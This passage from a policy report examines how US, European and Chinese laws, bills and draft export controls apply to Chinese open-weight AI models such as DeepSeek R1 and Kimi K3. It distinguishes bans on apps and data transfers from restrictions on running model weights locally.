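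It is less clear which derivatives the ban covers. A contractor could argue that Perplexity developed R1 1776, but DeepSeek did nearly all of that model's training. The argument would be much stronger for a Llama model that someone trained on R1's outputs. The law firm Freshfields advises that contractors have to investigate a model's origins and its developer's ownership. The ban does not depend on how a model behaves, so removing every political restriction from R1 would not by itself make it lawful to use on a Pentagon contract.

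Section 6604 of the same act requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from all their systems, according to Legis1. That presumably includes any copy of the weights stored on them.

Most state bans are narrower. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from government devices in January 2025, and New York followed in February. These orders targeted software that sends data to China. They don't clearly cover a state university that runs the weights on its own server, and they leave private companies free to use the app or the weights.

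Bills in Congress range from publicity to criminal penalties:

- Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Its wording is broad enough to cover downloading weights, and it is the only one of these bills that would clearly affect private users.
- The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would have the government list AI from foreign adversaries and stop federal agencies from using it. The weights would be covered inside agencies.
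- Representative Bill Huizenga's proposal would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models through improper querying, and consider sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). It targets the companies and doesn't ban their published weights.
- A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports. Publicity of this kind would leave the weights legal to use.

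Any of these that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to introduce them again.

The Commerce Department could restrict Chinese models without a new law. It has a programme for foreign technology that threatens national security, and used it in 2024 to ban products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Just Security suggests that the department could use the same power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. That would affect large models most, because their users depend on hosting companies to run them, but it would not erase private copies.

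Such a rule might also face a court challenge. The programme relies on an emergency powers law that exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 judges used that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights qualify. The department's separate Entity List, which includes Zhipu, restricts what Americans can export to the company but doesn't stop them from downloading GLM-5.3.

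### European action against DeepSeek's app

European regulators have acted against DeepSeek mainly over personal data. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, saying that DeepSeek was sending Germans' data to China without adequate protection.

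Neither action covers the weights. A hospital in Munich that runs R1 on its own server sends nothing to DeepSeek, although it remains responsible under data protection law for what it does with patients' records. When the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state administration in July 2025, the country's cybersecurity agency issued a warning that explicitly exempted open models run locally without contact with DeepSeek's servers.

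A regulator can block an app over data transfers without examining its answers about Taiwan. If a company then runs the model's weights instead of using the app, this removes the main legal objection but not any political restriction in the weights.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

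The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so the published weights of Kimi K3 and Qwen should be unaffected. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some future releases would need permission, since exempt technology needs no licence. The line between exempt and licensed releases may be hard to apply, because a laboratory could publish weights on a Chinese site first and then argue that the technology was already public.

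No final list appears to have come out by early December 2026. Exporters of technologies on the draft list must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These rules would control access, but they wouldn't require an exported model to keep its political restrictions or let the ministry change a copy that is already abroad. A licensing procedure could still influence values indirectly, because officials could ask for changes before a release. Webster thinks the government can already apply this kind of informal pressure. The tiers that Chinese scholars have proposed would give officials a similar opportunity to ask for changes.

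Shortly before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The government was still permissive in July, when Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's full weights a day ahead of schedule, as Cheung and Wang record. How far the draft supports the prediction depends on which models the final list restricts and how readily officials grant the simplified licences.

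If China withheld the weights of its strongest models but left their APIs open, foreign customers would be more exposed to Chinese political restrictions, because every answer would pass through the developer's filters and customers could not retrain the model.
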